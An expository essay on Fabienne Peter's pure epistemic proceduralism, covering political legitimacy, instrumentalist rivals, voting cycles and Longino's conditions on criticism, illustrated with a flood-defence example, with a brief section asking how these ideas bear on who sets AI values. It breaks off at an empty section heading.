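# Fabienne Peter's proceduralism, epistemic fairness in deliberation, and the setting of AI values

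## What is Peter's question, and what do her terms mean?

Political legitimacy is what makes a political decision binding, even on people who argued and voted against it. Many philosophers think legitimacy depends on the quality of the decision, others on how the community reached it. Fabienne Peter, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, argued between 2007 and 2009 that only the way of deciding counts. On her account, a decision is legitimate if it comes out of public deliberation that is both politically and epistemically fair. Deliberation is politically fair when members of the community can take part as equals. It is epistemically fair ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") when people can criticise claims to knowledge from many perspectives and nobody's word is given unjustified privilege. The decision does not also have to match an independently correct answer. Peter called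 this position pure epistemic proceduralism.

She introduced it in an article, *Democratic legitimacy and proceduralist social epistemology* (2007), defended it against its nearest rivals in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008), and wrote a book on the wider subject, *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009). Her view has since changed, and by 2023 she put well-established knowledge ahead of the public will. Her terms come mostly from the early works, and nearly all of them also have a looser everyday sense.

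### Legitimacy, popularity and justice

Suppose a town council debates a new tax for flood defences and then votes for it. One resident thinks the defences are a waste of money, and she may be right. The council can fine her if she refuses to pay, but a gang could also demand money and punish her for refusing. For the council's demand to differ from the gang's, the council needs a claim on her that holds even if she disagrees about the defences.

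Peter treats legitimacy as a set of conditions that a democratic decision must satisfy to have binding force. In *legitimacy and epistemic democracy*, an interview with Richard Marshall, she added that the political body must also be entitled to make the decision. Philosophers disagree about what legitimacy means for residents. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that a legitimate authority creates a duty to obey. Arthur Applbaum replies that people under a legitimate authority are subject to its power but do not thereby have a duty to obey its commands. Peter's arguments about procedure do not depend on who is right.

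The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" descriptively. As Peter explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he counted a regime as legitimate when the people living under it believe in its authority, whether because it is old, because they have faith in its leader or because they trust its legality. Social scientists find this useful, since Weber thought that such belief produces a steadier order than self-interest or habit does. Peter's concept is normative and concerns what would justify the belief. A government could use propaganda to become legitimate in Weber's sense without being entitled to rule, and a council could be fully entitled to pass a tax that most of the town resents.

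Justice is harder to separate from legitimacy, and some philosophers, such as Allen Buchanan, tie legitimacy to a minimal standard of justice. Peter follows John Rawls, whose work shaped most of this debate. Rawls thought that the two draw on the same political values but that legitimacy demands less. Institutions can therefore be legitimate and still unjust, though for Rawls they cannot be just and illegitimate. Peter gave Marshall two reasons for keeping the concepts apart. First, they apply to different things. An employment contract can be unjust, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is politically legitimate. Second, they have different requirements. If voters re-elect a member of parliament who has pushed unjust policies, and the election is properly run, it is legitimate because of how it was held. On one point she was moving away from Rawls, towards the view that a government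 can act illegitimately even when it imposes exactly what justice requires.

Peter works on the less demanding concept because people in politics usually do not know what justice requires and are often unsure of the plain facts, as she told Luc Foisneau in the 2017 interview *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*. They still have to decide, and if only just decisions could bind anyone, citizens would rarely be able to tell which decisions bound them. Rawls gives a further reason to expect lasting disagreement. People who all reason in good faith still end up with different views of what is valuable in life, which he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. Peter takes this as a premise. Her question is what must be true of the way a community decides for the result to bind members who still think, with good reasons, that it is wrong.

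### Judging by results, or by the way of deciding

The simplest answer is that the result must be good. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism, because its defenders treat a decision procedure as an instrument for producing good outcomes and judge its legitimacy only by how well it does so. They need a procedure-independent standard, a measure of how good a decision is regardless of how it was made. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall use an ideal of equal distribution, and they would see no loss of legitimacy in giving some citizens less political say if that brought society closer to the ideal.

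Instrumentalists can strongly support democracy. Some cite Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines. Others rely on the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem that if each voter is independently more likely than not to judge a question correctly, a majority is even more likely to do so, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. But their support is conditional, because someone who values elections only for their results has no grounds to object if a committee of experts gets better results.

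Proceduralists hold that legitimacy depends at least partly on features of the procedure itself, not only on its results. In a democracy, these features always include some form of political equality. Peter sides with the proceduralists because she thinks instrumentalists fail to respect reasonable pluralism and neglect what people learn by deciding together.

That leaves open what the procedure consists of. Aggregative accounts treat democracy as a way of adding up what individuals already want, typically by voting, while deliberative accounts treat it as public reasoning in which people examine their conflicting interests and may change them. Peter writes in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma* that equality for aggregative democrats comes down to "one person one vote", whereas deliberative democrats also ask whether everyone has access to the institutions in which the arguing takes place.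 A citizen whose vote counts fully but whom no newspaper or committee will hear is equal only in the aggregative sense.

Peter prefers deliberation but does not want it to replace voting. She told Marshall that a model aimed at consensus could only be oppressive, because it would silence disagreements that reasonable people continue to have. People deliberate first, then vote if they are still divided. Whether the option with the most votes is legitimate also depends on how the votes came about. She named the Brexit referendum as an example of a badly conducted vote.

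Defenders of epistemic democracy value democratic decision-making at least partly for the knowledge it can produce. Their view overlaps with both of the other accounts, since Condorcet's theorem concerns votes alone, while most recent epistemic democrats, Peter among them, focus on discussion. The usual version adds that there is already a correct decision for the voters to find. Peter accepts that democratic deliberation produces knowledge but does not require it to find an answer that was correct beforehand.

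### Pure and rational proceduralism

Peter classifies proceduralists using a distinction that Rawls drew about justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. In Rawls's example, several people want to share a cake equally, so one person cuts it and takes the last slice. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure that can guarantee the right result. The standard example is a criminal trial, where the court should convict a defendant if and only if the defendant committed the crime. Lawyers design the rules of evidence with that aim, but courts that follow every rule will still sometimes convict innocent people. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When people freely place fair bets, for example, the resulting distribution of money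 is fair whatever it happens to be.

Peter applies this distinction to legitimacy and gets two families of proceduralism. Pure proceduralists hold that only features of the procedure matter. Rational proceduralists, who correspond to both the perfect and the imperfect cases, require a fair procedure and also some quality in the outcomes. Most proceduralists belong to the rational family, because a majority can follow every rule and still adopt a racist policy, and many democrats will not accept that the rules alone could make such a policy binding. Joshua Cohen, a leading deliberative democrat, has described the resulting dilemma. If procedures suffice, oppressive decisions can count as legitimate, but if someone rules those decisions out without using democratic procedure, it is unclear what authority that person has.

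Peter finds both families in each account of democracy. Among aggregative democrats, her example of the pure family is the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that satisfies four conditions. The method must accept any combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond to changes of mind, so that one voter's switch breaks a tie. None of these conditions concerns whether the majority chooses well. Her example of the rational family is the economist Kenneth Arrow, who also wanted a voting method to produce collective preferences that are consistent with one another.

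Among deliberative democrats, those who argue from fairness, such as Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron, hold the pure position. On their view, people will always disagree about what makes a proposal good, so a fair way of settling the disagreement is the only source of legitimacy left. Peter places the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas on the rational side, because he holds that deliberation confers legitimacy only because citizens expect its results "to have a reasonable quality". In *Public Reason*, a chapter of the 2009 book, her example of the rational position is Philip Pettit, who looks for a form of collective rationality in the decisions. Among epistemic democrats, she contrasts herself with David Estlund, who prefers whichever recognisably democratic procedure best tends to find the correct answer.

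| Account of democracy | Pure proceduralism (only the procedure counts) | Rational proceduralism (outcomes count too) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | May: a fair way of counting votes | Arrow: fair counting, and consistent collective preferences |
| Deliberative | Fairness-based views: a fair process of discussion and decision | Habermas: inclusive discussion, and results of reasonable quality |
| Epistemic | Peter: politically and epistemically fair deliberation | Estlund: a democratic procedure that also tends to be correct |

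Some of these placements are rougher than the table suggests. Arrow did not offer a theory of legitimacy; Peter infers one from the way he posed his problem. Arrow's test also differs from Estlund's, since it concerns whether the group's preferences are coherent, not whether they are right. Habermas's placement is debatable too, because the claim that citizens expect reasonable results is weaker than the claim that each result must pass a test.

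In Peter's writings of 2007 to 2009, "rational proceduralism" names the family of views she opposes, although people sometimes apply the phrase to her own view, which is a form of pure proceduralism. "Rational" here refers to an added condition on outcomes and does not imply that pure proceduralists are less reasonable. Estlund's terminology is also confusing, because he calls his theory "epistemic proceduralism" while Peter calls hers "pure epistemic proceduralism". He sometimes describes his theory as purely procedural on the ground that a mistaken decision can still be legitimate. Peter replies that the same is true of a criminal trial. Estlund uses an independent standard of correctness to select the procedure, so his proceduralism is imperfect, not pure, by Rawls's definitions. Peter therefore relabels it "rational epistemic proceduralism".

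### Three voters who go round in a circle

Another of Condorcet's discoveries most clearly illustrates the difference between the columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it in much this form. Three committee members must choose one of three policies, A, B and C. The first ranks them A>B>C, the second B>C>A and the third C>A>B. Each ranking is sensible. The committee then votes on the policies in pairs.

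- A against B: the first and third members prefer A, so A wins 2 to 1.
- B against C: the first and second members prefer B, so B wins 2 to 1.
- C against A: the second and third members prefer C, so C wins 2 to 1.

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a cycle, so whichever policy the committee adopts, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative.

It also gives great power to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the committee votes on two policies first and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The policy held back until last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any result she likes.

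Someone who thinks as Arrow did would see this as a defect in the decision. A person who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not have a coherent view, and it is hard to see why a group's preferences should have authority when they are equally incoherent. A better voting system cannot remove the problem altogether, because Arrow proved that with three or more options no method can always produce consistent collective preferences while also accepting every possible set of individual rankings, respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and letting no single person dictate the result. If legitimacy requires both fair counting and consistency, no voting method can guarantee it.

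Peter accepts the theorem but rejects the requirement. She agrees that a chair who rigs the agenda destroys the legitimacy of the result, but she blames the rigging itself. Her remedy is to make agenda-setting transparent and open to deliberation. If the committee has chosen its options and its order of voting in a robustly democratic way, she told Marshall, it does not matter that another agenda would have produced another winner. She also resists demanding consistency over time, because circumstances change between votes and an apparent reversal may be a choice between options that people have described too crudely.

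A critic can rightly object that even an honest order of voting is arbitrary, and that in this committee the order decides the outcome. But the arbitrariness would remain without an agenda, because the three rankings are symmetrical between A, B and C. Any rule that treats the members alike and the policies alike must therefore leave all three policies tied, and something besides the rankings has to break the tie. On Arrow's side, the cycle shows that the vote has not revealed any collective preference that could justify the outcome. A pure proceduralist replies that no collective preference existed before the vote, just as no right distribution of money existed before the gamblers sat down. On this view, the outcome cannot have failed to match one, and it can fairly be judged only by how the committee conducted itself.

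### Why the question arises for AI

A few organisations choose the values that widely used AI systems act on, through the principles they write and the way they train and test the systems. Their choices affect very many people who had no part in them and who disagree about values in the way Rawls described. An instrumentalist would ask only whether the organisations choose well. On Peter's early view, that would not be enough if the choice is a political decision. Her own distinction between justice and legitimacy raises a difficulty here, because a company's contracts can be unjust without being politically illegitimate, and most AI developers are companies. But philosophers no longer confine legitimacy to states. Buchanan and Robert Keohane apply it to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund because these bodies issue rules, attach consequences to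 breaking them and claim the authority to do so. How far the same is true of an AI developer is debatable. The more a developer resembles these bodies, the more its users are in the position of the resident with the tax bill, who wants to know why the decision should bind her even if it turns out to be a good one.

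## Why does Peter deny that good results make a decision legitimate?

### The case for judging by results

An instrumentalist would tell the resident with the tax bill that the decision binds her because it does good, or because it comes from a system of government that does people more good than any other. Richard Arneson takes the second view in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He argues that when a democratic government is legitimate, and so may force people to obey, this is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Since he compares whole systems over long periods, a single good or bad decision does not settle whether a government is legitimate. He does not count the all-knowing despots of philosophical examples as feasible alternatives. Arneson agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate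 government today must be democratic, but he disagrees with other democrats about why.

Many of them would say that democracy rests on a principle of equal political standing. In *Democracy and Equality* (2007), Steven Wall argues that this principle, in its most plausible versions, does not independently justify democracy. Suppose that under equal voting, rich districts on a hill have for decades kept flood defences away from poor districts by the river. Giving the riverside extra votes, or putting a commissioner in charge of the flood budget, would make the residents' lives more equal and save some of them from drowning, so Arneson and Wall would accept either change as legitimate. Anyone who objects in the name of equality has to explain why equal votes matter more than equal safety. Philosophers who value democracy as part of a society in which nobody stands above anybody else face the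 same problem. In *Social equality and the conditional justifiability of political inequality*, Kobayashi (2024) asks them why they should not support a non-democratic regime if it does better.

John Stuart Mill had already attacked the idea that people have a natural claim to an equal vote. Defenders of that idea say that everyone has an equal claim to control their own government. Mill replied that a vote also gives each person power over everyone else, and that people have no equal claim to that power. Cerovac (2016) explains in *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account of Democratic Legitimacy* that Mill wanted everyone to have a say but educated citizens to have more votes, and that he did not mean this as a temporary measure. On Mill's view, the resident who demands an equal vote on the flood defences is also demanding power over whether her neighbour's house floods.

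Matthias Brinkmann defends instrumentalism at book length in *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy* (2024). According to the review in *Choice* (2025), he holds that political power is morally permissible to the extent that it promotes justice effectively, and he accepts that a government can be legitimate even if no one has a duty to obey it. Fabian Wendt, in a 2025 review, contrasts this with the mainstream view that legitimate institutions have a right to rule. Brinkmann has less to prove than Peter's other opponents because he needs to show only that the council may collect the tax, while Peter asks what makes the decision binding on the resident. Someone could consistently hold that good results permit a government to act and that only a fair procedure makes its decisions binding.

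### From disagreement to fair procedures

Peter builds her first argument against instrumentalism on reasonable pluralism and on Amartya Sen's distinction between well-being and agency. A person's well-being is how well her life goes. Her agency is her capacity to form and pursue goals, some of which may do nothing for her well-being. The resident might want the town to preserve a marsh that she never visits, even if this leaves her house at greater risk. A planner who knew exactly how each scheme would affect her well-being would still not know what she wanted for the town. Sen concludes that information about people's well-being is not enough even for evaluating outcomes.

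1. Members of a democratic community disagree, with good reasons, about which arrangements are best for their society.
2. A legitimate way of deciding must respect this disagreement.
3. People's differing values are the work of their agency, so respecting the disagreement means respecting people as agents and not merely looking after their well-being.
4. Respecting people as agents means letting them take part in evaluating and choosing the arrangements they will live under.
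5. People who disagree can do this together only through inclusive, fair procedures.
6. Such procedures are therefore part of what makes decisions legitimate, whatever results they have.
7. Instrumentalists deny this, so instrumentalism is false.

In *Peter on Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher questions the pluralism Peter starts from. Philosophers often defend pluralism with examples of painful choices between two goods, and Danaher thinks these may show only that the two are equally desirable. But Peter doesn't need values themselves to be plural. She needs only the claim that reasonable people hold different views of what is good, which could be true even if one of those views were correct. Danaher also suggests that respect for agency could support participation without pluralism. It might support a right to be heard, but if all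 the residents wanted the same things for the same reasons, any one of them could decide for the rest. They need a procedure that is fair between them because they disagree.

An instrumentalist might accept that people disagree but deny that they disagree much about important matters, since everyone in the town wants to avoid drowning. Peter replies that the depth of a disagreement is a separate question from what it takes to respect it. The political theorist Laura Valentini argues that where reasonable disagreement about justice is thin, people should value democracy only for its results, if at all, and that where it is deep, they should also value it for its own sake. She finds deep disagreement throughout real politics, so her conclusion is close to Peter's. Her distinction is still a useful correction, because if the residents agree on everything except which pump is more reliable, it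 is hard to see how leaving the choice to an engineer would fail to respect anyone's agency.

Instrumentalists can also try to choose a standard that does not take sides. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, judges political systems by their tendency to make good decisions, while staying impartial between conceptions of justice. In practice he favours systems that increase the knowledge and moral motivation of the people who decide, and he thinks democracy does this best. This meets the complaint that instrumentalists impose one disputed ideal on everyone. Peter can still object that Bennett includes people because they decide well. If a small, well-informed and well-meaning group decided better, his standard would favour that group, and everyone else would lose the say in decisions that she thinks respect for agency requires.

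The move from agency to fair procedures is less secure. Mill's scheme seems to satisfy the fourth premise, since everyone has at least one vote and so takes part in evaluating the options. Only the word "fair" in the fifth premise excludes it. Peter needs a separate reason for thinking that agents are owed an equal part. Man-kong Li (2022) offers one in reply to Wall's defence of plural voting, arguing that people have an interest in being equal authors of their community and that this interest is part of what equal citizenship means. Wall will not find that neutral, but it answers Mill's point about power. If a vote is power over others, citizens with extra votes have more power over their neighbours than their neighbours have over them.

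An instrumentalist might count participation as a good result, which a system of government would then have to promote alongside health and income. Mill comes close to this. One of his two tests of a government was whether it improves the intelligence and virtue of its citizens, and he thought that people need to take part in politics to develop. Cerovac points out that Mill is still an instrumentalist, because better citizens are also a consequence.

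Peter can answer that anyone who treats participation as one good result among others must be willing to trade it for the rest. If schools improved people more than elections did, Mill would have one less reason to hold elections. If banning an unpopular minority brought more residents to council meetings, someone who wanted as much participation as possible would have to count the ban as a gain, even though it denied the minority what respect for their agency requires. An instrumentalist could give each person's participation so much weight that no such trade was ever worthwhile. But reasonable people disagree about that weight too, and whoever fixes it in advance has done part of the evaluating for them. Peter's answer will not persuade people who want to be able to make such trades, for instance when equal votes would lead to deaths on the riverside, because they will see that ability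 as an advantage of their view.

Peter also draws support from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's 1997 essay on Kant and revolution. Korsgaard argues that a group needs procedures for making decisions if it is to act together, rather than have some members impose their private wills on the rest. These procedures "confer normativity on" their results. They have authority because the group cannot form a general will without them, so members must stand by the results they actually produce. If a town votes on whether to build a flood wall, for example, the losing side cannot claim that the town's real decision was different, because the town had made no decision before the vote. McBride, in *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation*, likewise argues that proceduralists can explain how citizens act as a collective better than instrumentalists can.

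Korsgaard's point shows how a decision can bind people who think it is wrong, which instrumentalists find difficult to explain. But it does not determine which procedure a group should use. A town can act through a hereditary mayor or by drawing lots. Peter needs the premise about agency to rule out the mayor, and that premise does not follow from the fact that groups need procedures.

Yet people disagree about procedures as well as results. Mill thought equal voting wrong in principle, and Wall thinks political equality has no independent force. If disagreement rules out a standard of good results, it seems to rule out a standard of fair procedure too. In his 2004 essay *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just*, Arneson rejects the idea that people can know which procedures are fair without knowing what justice requires. According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, the essay finds no good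 non-instrumental grounds for democracy.

Peter admits part of the difficulty and calls it the political egalitarian's dilemma. She told Marshall that wealthy citizens can influence politics in ways that poor citizens cannot, and that people outside the mainstream struggle to be heard. Real political equality therefore seems to require a good deal of social and economic equality. But how much social and economic equality a society should have is a controversial question of the kind that citizens should decide democratically. If the conditions of legitimacy already include an answer, citizens lose the chance to deliberate about it, but if the conditions require only formal equality, many citizens cannot take part as equals.

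Peter replies to the wider objection that the dispute is over what political equality requires. In *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, she writes that there cannot be much dispute that democratic legitimacy requires some condition of political equality, although people specify it in many ways. That is a fair answer to other democrats, but Wall rejects the requirement itself. She could respond to him that citizens can use an inclusive procedure to change the procedure, whereas people who reject a ruler's standard of good results may have no way to contest it. This is an advantage, but a limited one. Mill's citizens could also vote to change their system, so the argument supports including everyone more clearly than it supports equal votes. Somebody also has to choose the first procedure before there is a fair procedure for choosing it.

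### What people learn by deciding together

Even if the argument from pluralism is sound, it shows only that a fair procedure is necessary. Peter accordingly concludes that the democratic process is "at least one of the sources" of a decision's normative force. Suppose the residents adopt a rule that a decision binds them only if they reached it fairly and it does not knowingly leave a neighbourhood to drown. This is a mixed view, because it tests the outcome as well as the procedure. No reasonable resident wants to drown a neighbourhood, so the rule does not override anyone's reasonable values, and the residents still evaluate everything else for themselves. The argument from pluralism therefore gives no reason to reject the rule. Peter grants that David Estlund's mixed theory gives democratic procedures an irreducible role and respects individual agency.

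Peter needs her other argument, about learning, to reach a purely procedural view. It starts from Sen's observation that people cannot even form an idea of their needs without public discussion.

1. Before they deliberate, people often do not know what their common problems are, what they need or which policies are available.
2. Public deliberation brings many perspectives to bear on these questions and shapes the answers. Sen calls this the constructive function of democracy.
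3. A good account of democratic legitimacy must recognise this function.
4. Instrumentalists judge procedures by an ideal outcome that they take to be identifiable without them, and so they neglect it.
5. Instrumentalism is therefore inadequate.

Suppose the council calls a meeting to choose between a high wall and a low one. A woman from the riverside reports that water comes up through the drains long before the river overflows. A care worker says several of her clients could not climb the stairs to escape a flood. A fisherman fears that either wall would close the harbour, and other residents begin to ask whether they still want to be a fishing town. By the end of the evening, the residents have a different problem from the one on the agenda and options that nobody had proposed.

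The fourth premise is true only of what Peter calls naive instrumentalists, who assume that they can identify the best outcome without asking people. Sophisticated instrumentalists welcome the meeting, because a council that knows about the drains will make a better decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hélène Landemore similarly argues that people with diverse perspectives can make better decisions than groups of experts. Danaher objects to Peter that if pooling information and weighing arguments are essential for finding the truth, instrumentalists have a reason to value deliberation always, not just when it happens to be useful.

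Peter can reply that instrumentalists still misdescribe what the participants are doing. If deliberation is a search for an answer that is already correct, people who keep dissenting after the group has found it are simply mistaken. She agrees with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that dissent is productive even after a decision, because it exposes faults in the policy and prompts a search for a better one. Cristina Lafont makes a related complaint that epistemic instrumentalists treat citizens as suppliers of information, when a democracy owes each of them a justification. A sophisticated instrumentalist can answer the point about dissent. Mill defended free speech partly because a suppressed opinion might be true, and anyone who admits that majorities make mistakes has the same reason to welcome dissent after a vote. Lafont's complaint is harder to answer, but it concerns what citizens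 are owed, which brings the dispute back to respect for agency.

The stronger reply depends on what "constructive" means. The drains were backing up before the woman spoke, so the residents discovered that problem rather than created it. A sophisticated instrumentalist can account for this fully. But when the residents ask whether they want to remain a fishing town, many may have no settled view, and they may form one only by hearing what the harbour means to others. There may then be no earlier answer for them to find. Sen's remark about needs fits both cases, and he does not use it to dismiss results, since he also credits democracy with an instrumental role in the same passage.

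Peter reaches the pure view by comparing rival theories. She thinks that Estlund respects pluralism but gives too limited an account of learning, because he values diverse perspectives only as a means to correct decisions. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, gives a much fuller account, in which citizens inquire together into their common problems. But he has to assume that they share goals for judging solutions, and reasonable pluralism makes that doubtful. Peter concludes that only her theory both respects pluralism and gives an adequate account of learning, because it sets conditions on the process of deliberation and none on the results. Since she accepts that Estlund respects pluralism, her case against him depends entirely on the constructive function.

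Peter gives good reasons to think that Estlund undervalues learning, but a mixed theorist could give learning a larger place and still keep a test of outcomes. To rule this out, she needs the further claim that any such test gets in the way of learning. She argues that people who give weight to correctness tend to treat lasting dissent as error. This is plausible if they ask whether every decision was correct. It is much less plausible for the rule against drowning a neighbourhood, which leaves the residents free to argue about walls, drains and the harbour for as long as they like.

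The constructive function also changes what a fair procedure must include, and Peter's argument is stronger here. Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a town could just as well toss a coin. Peter answers that a coin can pick an option but cannot help people form their preferences or decide what belongs on the agenda. Equal votes and speaking time do not guarantee this either. If the council assumes that a woman from the riverside cannot understand drainage, she can speak as long as everyone else and the town will still build the wrong defences. This is why Peter requires epistemic as well as political fairness.

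## What does epistemic fairness require?

A council can let the woman from the riverside speak but ignore what she knows. To explain what goes wrong in this case, Peter needs an account of how people should produce knowledge together. That account cannot depend on whether they reach the right answer, because Peter has rejected procedure-independent standards.

### Two ways to judge an inquiry

Peter starts from a distinction that the philosopher Alvin Goldman drew in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) between ways of judging social practices that produce knowledge. Goldman calls his own view "veritistic", from the Latin for truth. He judges a practice by how far it helps or hinders people in acquiring knowledge, which he uses in a weak sense to mean true belief. On this view, peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers to check an article before publication, is a good practice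 if it leaves readers with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Pragmatists, as Goldman describes them, care about usefulness instead, so they would ask whether the reviewed research cures more patients.

Goldman calls both approaches consequentialist because they judge a practice by its effects. A proceduralist looks at "the intrinsic merits of intellectual practices", asking whether the reviewers gave reasons, whether the author could answer them, and whether a famous author was treated more leniently. Peter wants a theory of this type for democracy. Estlund had written that procedural fairness "is not a cognitive process", but Peter thinks the right sort of fairness is one.

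### Why criticism is part of justification

Peter uses the theory that the philosopher of science Helen Longino sets out in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001). Longino was writing after the "science wars", in which sociologists argued that social factors explain which theories scientists accept, while philosophers defended the rationality of science. She thinks both sides wrongly assumed that a social practice cannot also be rational.

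Her argument begins with the gap between data and hypotheses that she describes in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. Suppose researchers find that animals exposed to a certain hormone behave in a certain way. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if the researchers also assume that hormones regulate such processes and are not by-products of them. The data do not establish that assumption. Researchers seldom state such assumptions because their colleagues share them. Social values can enter science through these assumptions without anyone being dishonest.

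Even a careful researcher cannot correct an assumption she has never noticed, so someone who does not share it has to point it out. Longino concludes that criticism from a variety of perspectives is part of what justifies a claim, alongside testing it against data. On her definition, a community may accept a theory at a given time if two things hold. First, the available data must support the theory in light of reasoning and background assumptions that have survived criticism from as many perspectives as the community can reach at that time. Second, the community's way of arguing must meet the conditions for effective criticism. A theory that researchers were justified in accepting last year may therefore lose its justification when new critics arrive, even if the old data are still sound.

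The same gap exists in politics. Suppose a flood agency can afford a tidal barrier across only one of two inlets. One inlet has a marina surrounded by large houses, and the other has an old quay surrounded by blocks of rented flats. The agency's engineers build a model that counts only property losses. They estimate that each inlet floods once in fifty years and that a flood destroys a fifth of the buildings' value.

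| | Marina | Old quay |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 200 houses at £500,000 | 600 flats at £100,000 |
| Residents | 500 | 1,500 |
| Property loss in one flood | £20 million | £12 million |
| Average property loss per year | £400,000 | £240,000 |
| Average number of people flooded out per year | 10 | 30 |

The engineers recommend the marina. Their arithmetic is correct and nobody has lied, but their figures support the marina only if the harm of a flood is the damage to buildings. If they had counted people, the same figures would have supported the quay by three to one.

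### Longino's four conditions

Longino first requires publicly recognised forums in which people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Peter stresses that criticism must appear in the same forums as the original work, so that it is not marginalised. A journal that prints discoveries but refuses to print criticism of them fails this test. So does the flood agency if its engineers adopt the model at an internal meeting and then invite the public to a hearing on the design of the marina barrier. The tenants from the quay may speak at length there, but nobody can reopen the choice of site. To pass, the agency would have to present the model and hear objections at the same meeting, while it can still change the model. It could still keep the model after hearing them, since the requirement does not determine the outcome.

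Longino also requires uptake of criticism, because a place to object is of little use if nothing happens afterwards. A community must not only tolerate dissent but also change its beliefs over time in response to argument. Critics must also take account of the replies they receive. Suppose the woman from the riverside tells the agency that the drains flood the quay even in years when the inlet does not overflow. If an official thanks her, files the remark and issues an identical report, the agency has failed to meet the condition. If the engineers put gauges in the drains, they may find that the quay floods once in twenty years. The average property loss there would then rise to £600,000 a year, and the quay would rank above the marina even on the agency's own measure. If the gauges instead showed that she was wrong, the engineers would meet the condition by explaining the readings to her,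 and she would have to answer them.

Longino also requires public standards for assessing theories and observations, so that critics and defenders have common ground to argue from. These include the aims of the research, its methodological rules and its ethical guidelines. The agency breaches this condition if it dismisses the tenants' flood diaries as anecdotes while relying on an estate agent's rough guess at house prices, because nobody can tell what evidence it would accept. Publishing the standard solves that problem, but if the published aim is to reduce property losses, the agency can call the tenants' complaint about losing their homes irrelevant and be right by its own standard. Longino therefore makes the standards themselves open to criticism, so the tenants can ask why the agency measures harm in pounds. The town might decide to count people, buildings or some mixture. Longino's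 condition does not favour any of these measures, but it does require the agency to state its measure and defend it against objections.

Longino's remaining condition, tempered equality of intellectual authority, concerns whose objections carry weight. Peter describes it as a warning against treating social, political or economic privilege as if it were knowledge. Excluding women and members of some racial minorities from scientific education breaches it, an example of Longino's that Hicks quotes in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*. Hicks also quotes her demand that communities actively cultivate dissenting voices, and notes that she called the equality "tempered" because people differ in ability and training. Suppose the marina's owners hire a consultant who meets the engineers every month, while the tenants get three minutes each at a hearing. If the engineers believe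 the consultant because of who he represents, they breach the condition, even if everything he tells them is true. They can still trust a hydrologist over a tenant about the height of the tides without breaching it.

Peter says that Longino's conditions specify where, why, how and by whom criticism should take place. She thinks the conditions on forums and equal authority plainly do not refer to a correct outcome, but concedes that this is less plain for uptake and standards. The drain gauges show that criticism can change people's minds without moving them towards something, though it is natural to think otherwise. The agency could respond properly whichever way the readings came out, and an observer could check that it had done so without knowing how often the quay floods.

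### What Peter adds, and the contrast with Kitcher

Longino asks when a scientific community's claims count as knowledge. Peter applies Longino's conditions to democratic decisions and makes them part of what legitimacy requires, though she does not claim that Longino's list is the only possible one. She includes them, along with equal opportunities to take part, among the conditions of a fair democratic procedure. They apply when officials gather and analyse facts as well as when people debate finished proposals. In the barrier case, the decision could therefore lack legitimacy even if every resident had an equal vote on the engineers' recommendation, because the property model had already determined which site looked better.

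Real regulators face choices like the agency's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes Heather Douglas's study of research on dioxins, which are toxic chemicals. Scientists had to choose how to classify borderline tissue samples, which model of dose and response to use, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. One set of choices favoured public health and another favoured industry. Kristin Shrader-Frechette has argued that members of the public should join deliberations about the health effects of pollutants and their exposure limits. Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, recommends Longino's norms for scientific advisers on different grounds, as a way to prevent marginalisation and help advisers contribute to legitimate policies.

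Peter shows what is distinctive about Longino's approach by comparing it with that of another philosopher of science, Philip Kitcher. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher compared scientific knowledge to maps. A map can be accurate, but what it shows depends on what its makers want it for. Similarly, the questions scientists find important depend partly on social interests. Kitcher proposed the ideal of "well-ordered science", in which research pursues the questions that a representative and well-informed public would choose after deliberating. In *Science and the Common Good*, Longino summarises this as public control over the research agenda and the applications of science, but not over its methods.

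Suppose the town runs its flood research this way. The public asks the agency to find out where a barrier would prevent the most harm, the engineers investigate, and the public decides what to do with the answer. During the investigation, the engineers come to treat "harm" as "damage to buildings". Peter objects that Kitcher treats background assumptions as unproblematic, and so has no democratic check at this stage. Kitcher could answer that a well-informed public would have told the engineers what to count. But people put a question on the agenda only when they realise that it is open, and nobody has thought to question a shared assumption.

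The contrast fits Kitcher's 2001 book better than his later work. In *The Third Way*, a review of Longino's book, Kitcher (2002) accepted that people with relevantly different points of view should take part in the research itself. His 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, discusses how people come to accept scientific claims and what part diversity and dissent play within science, according to Brown's review of the same name. Peter's objection still applies to anyone who thinks that democracy has no further role in expert advice once the public has chosen the questions.

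### Are the conditions only a means to truth?

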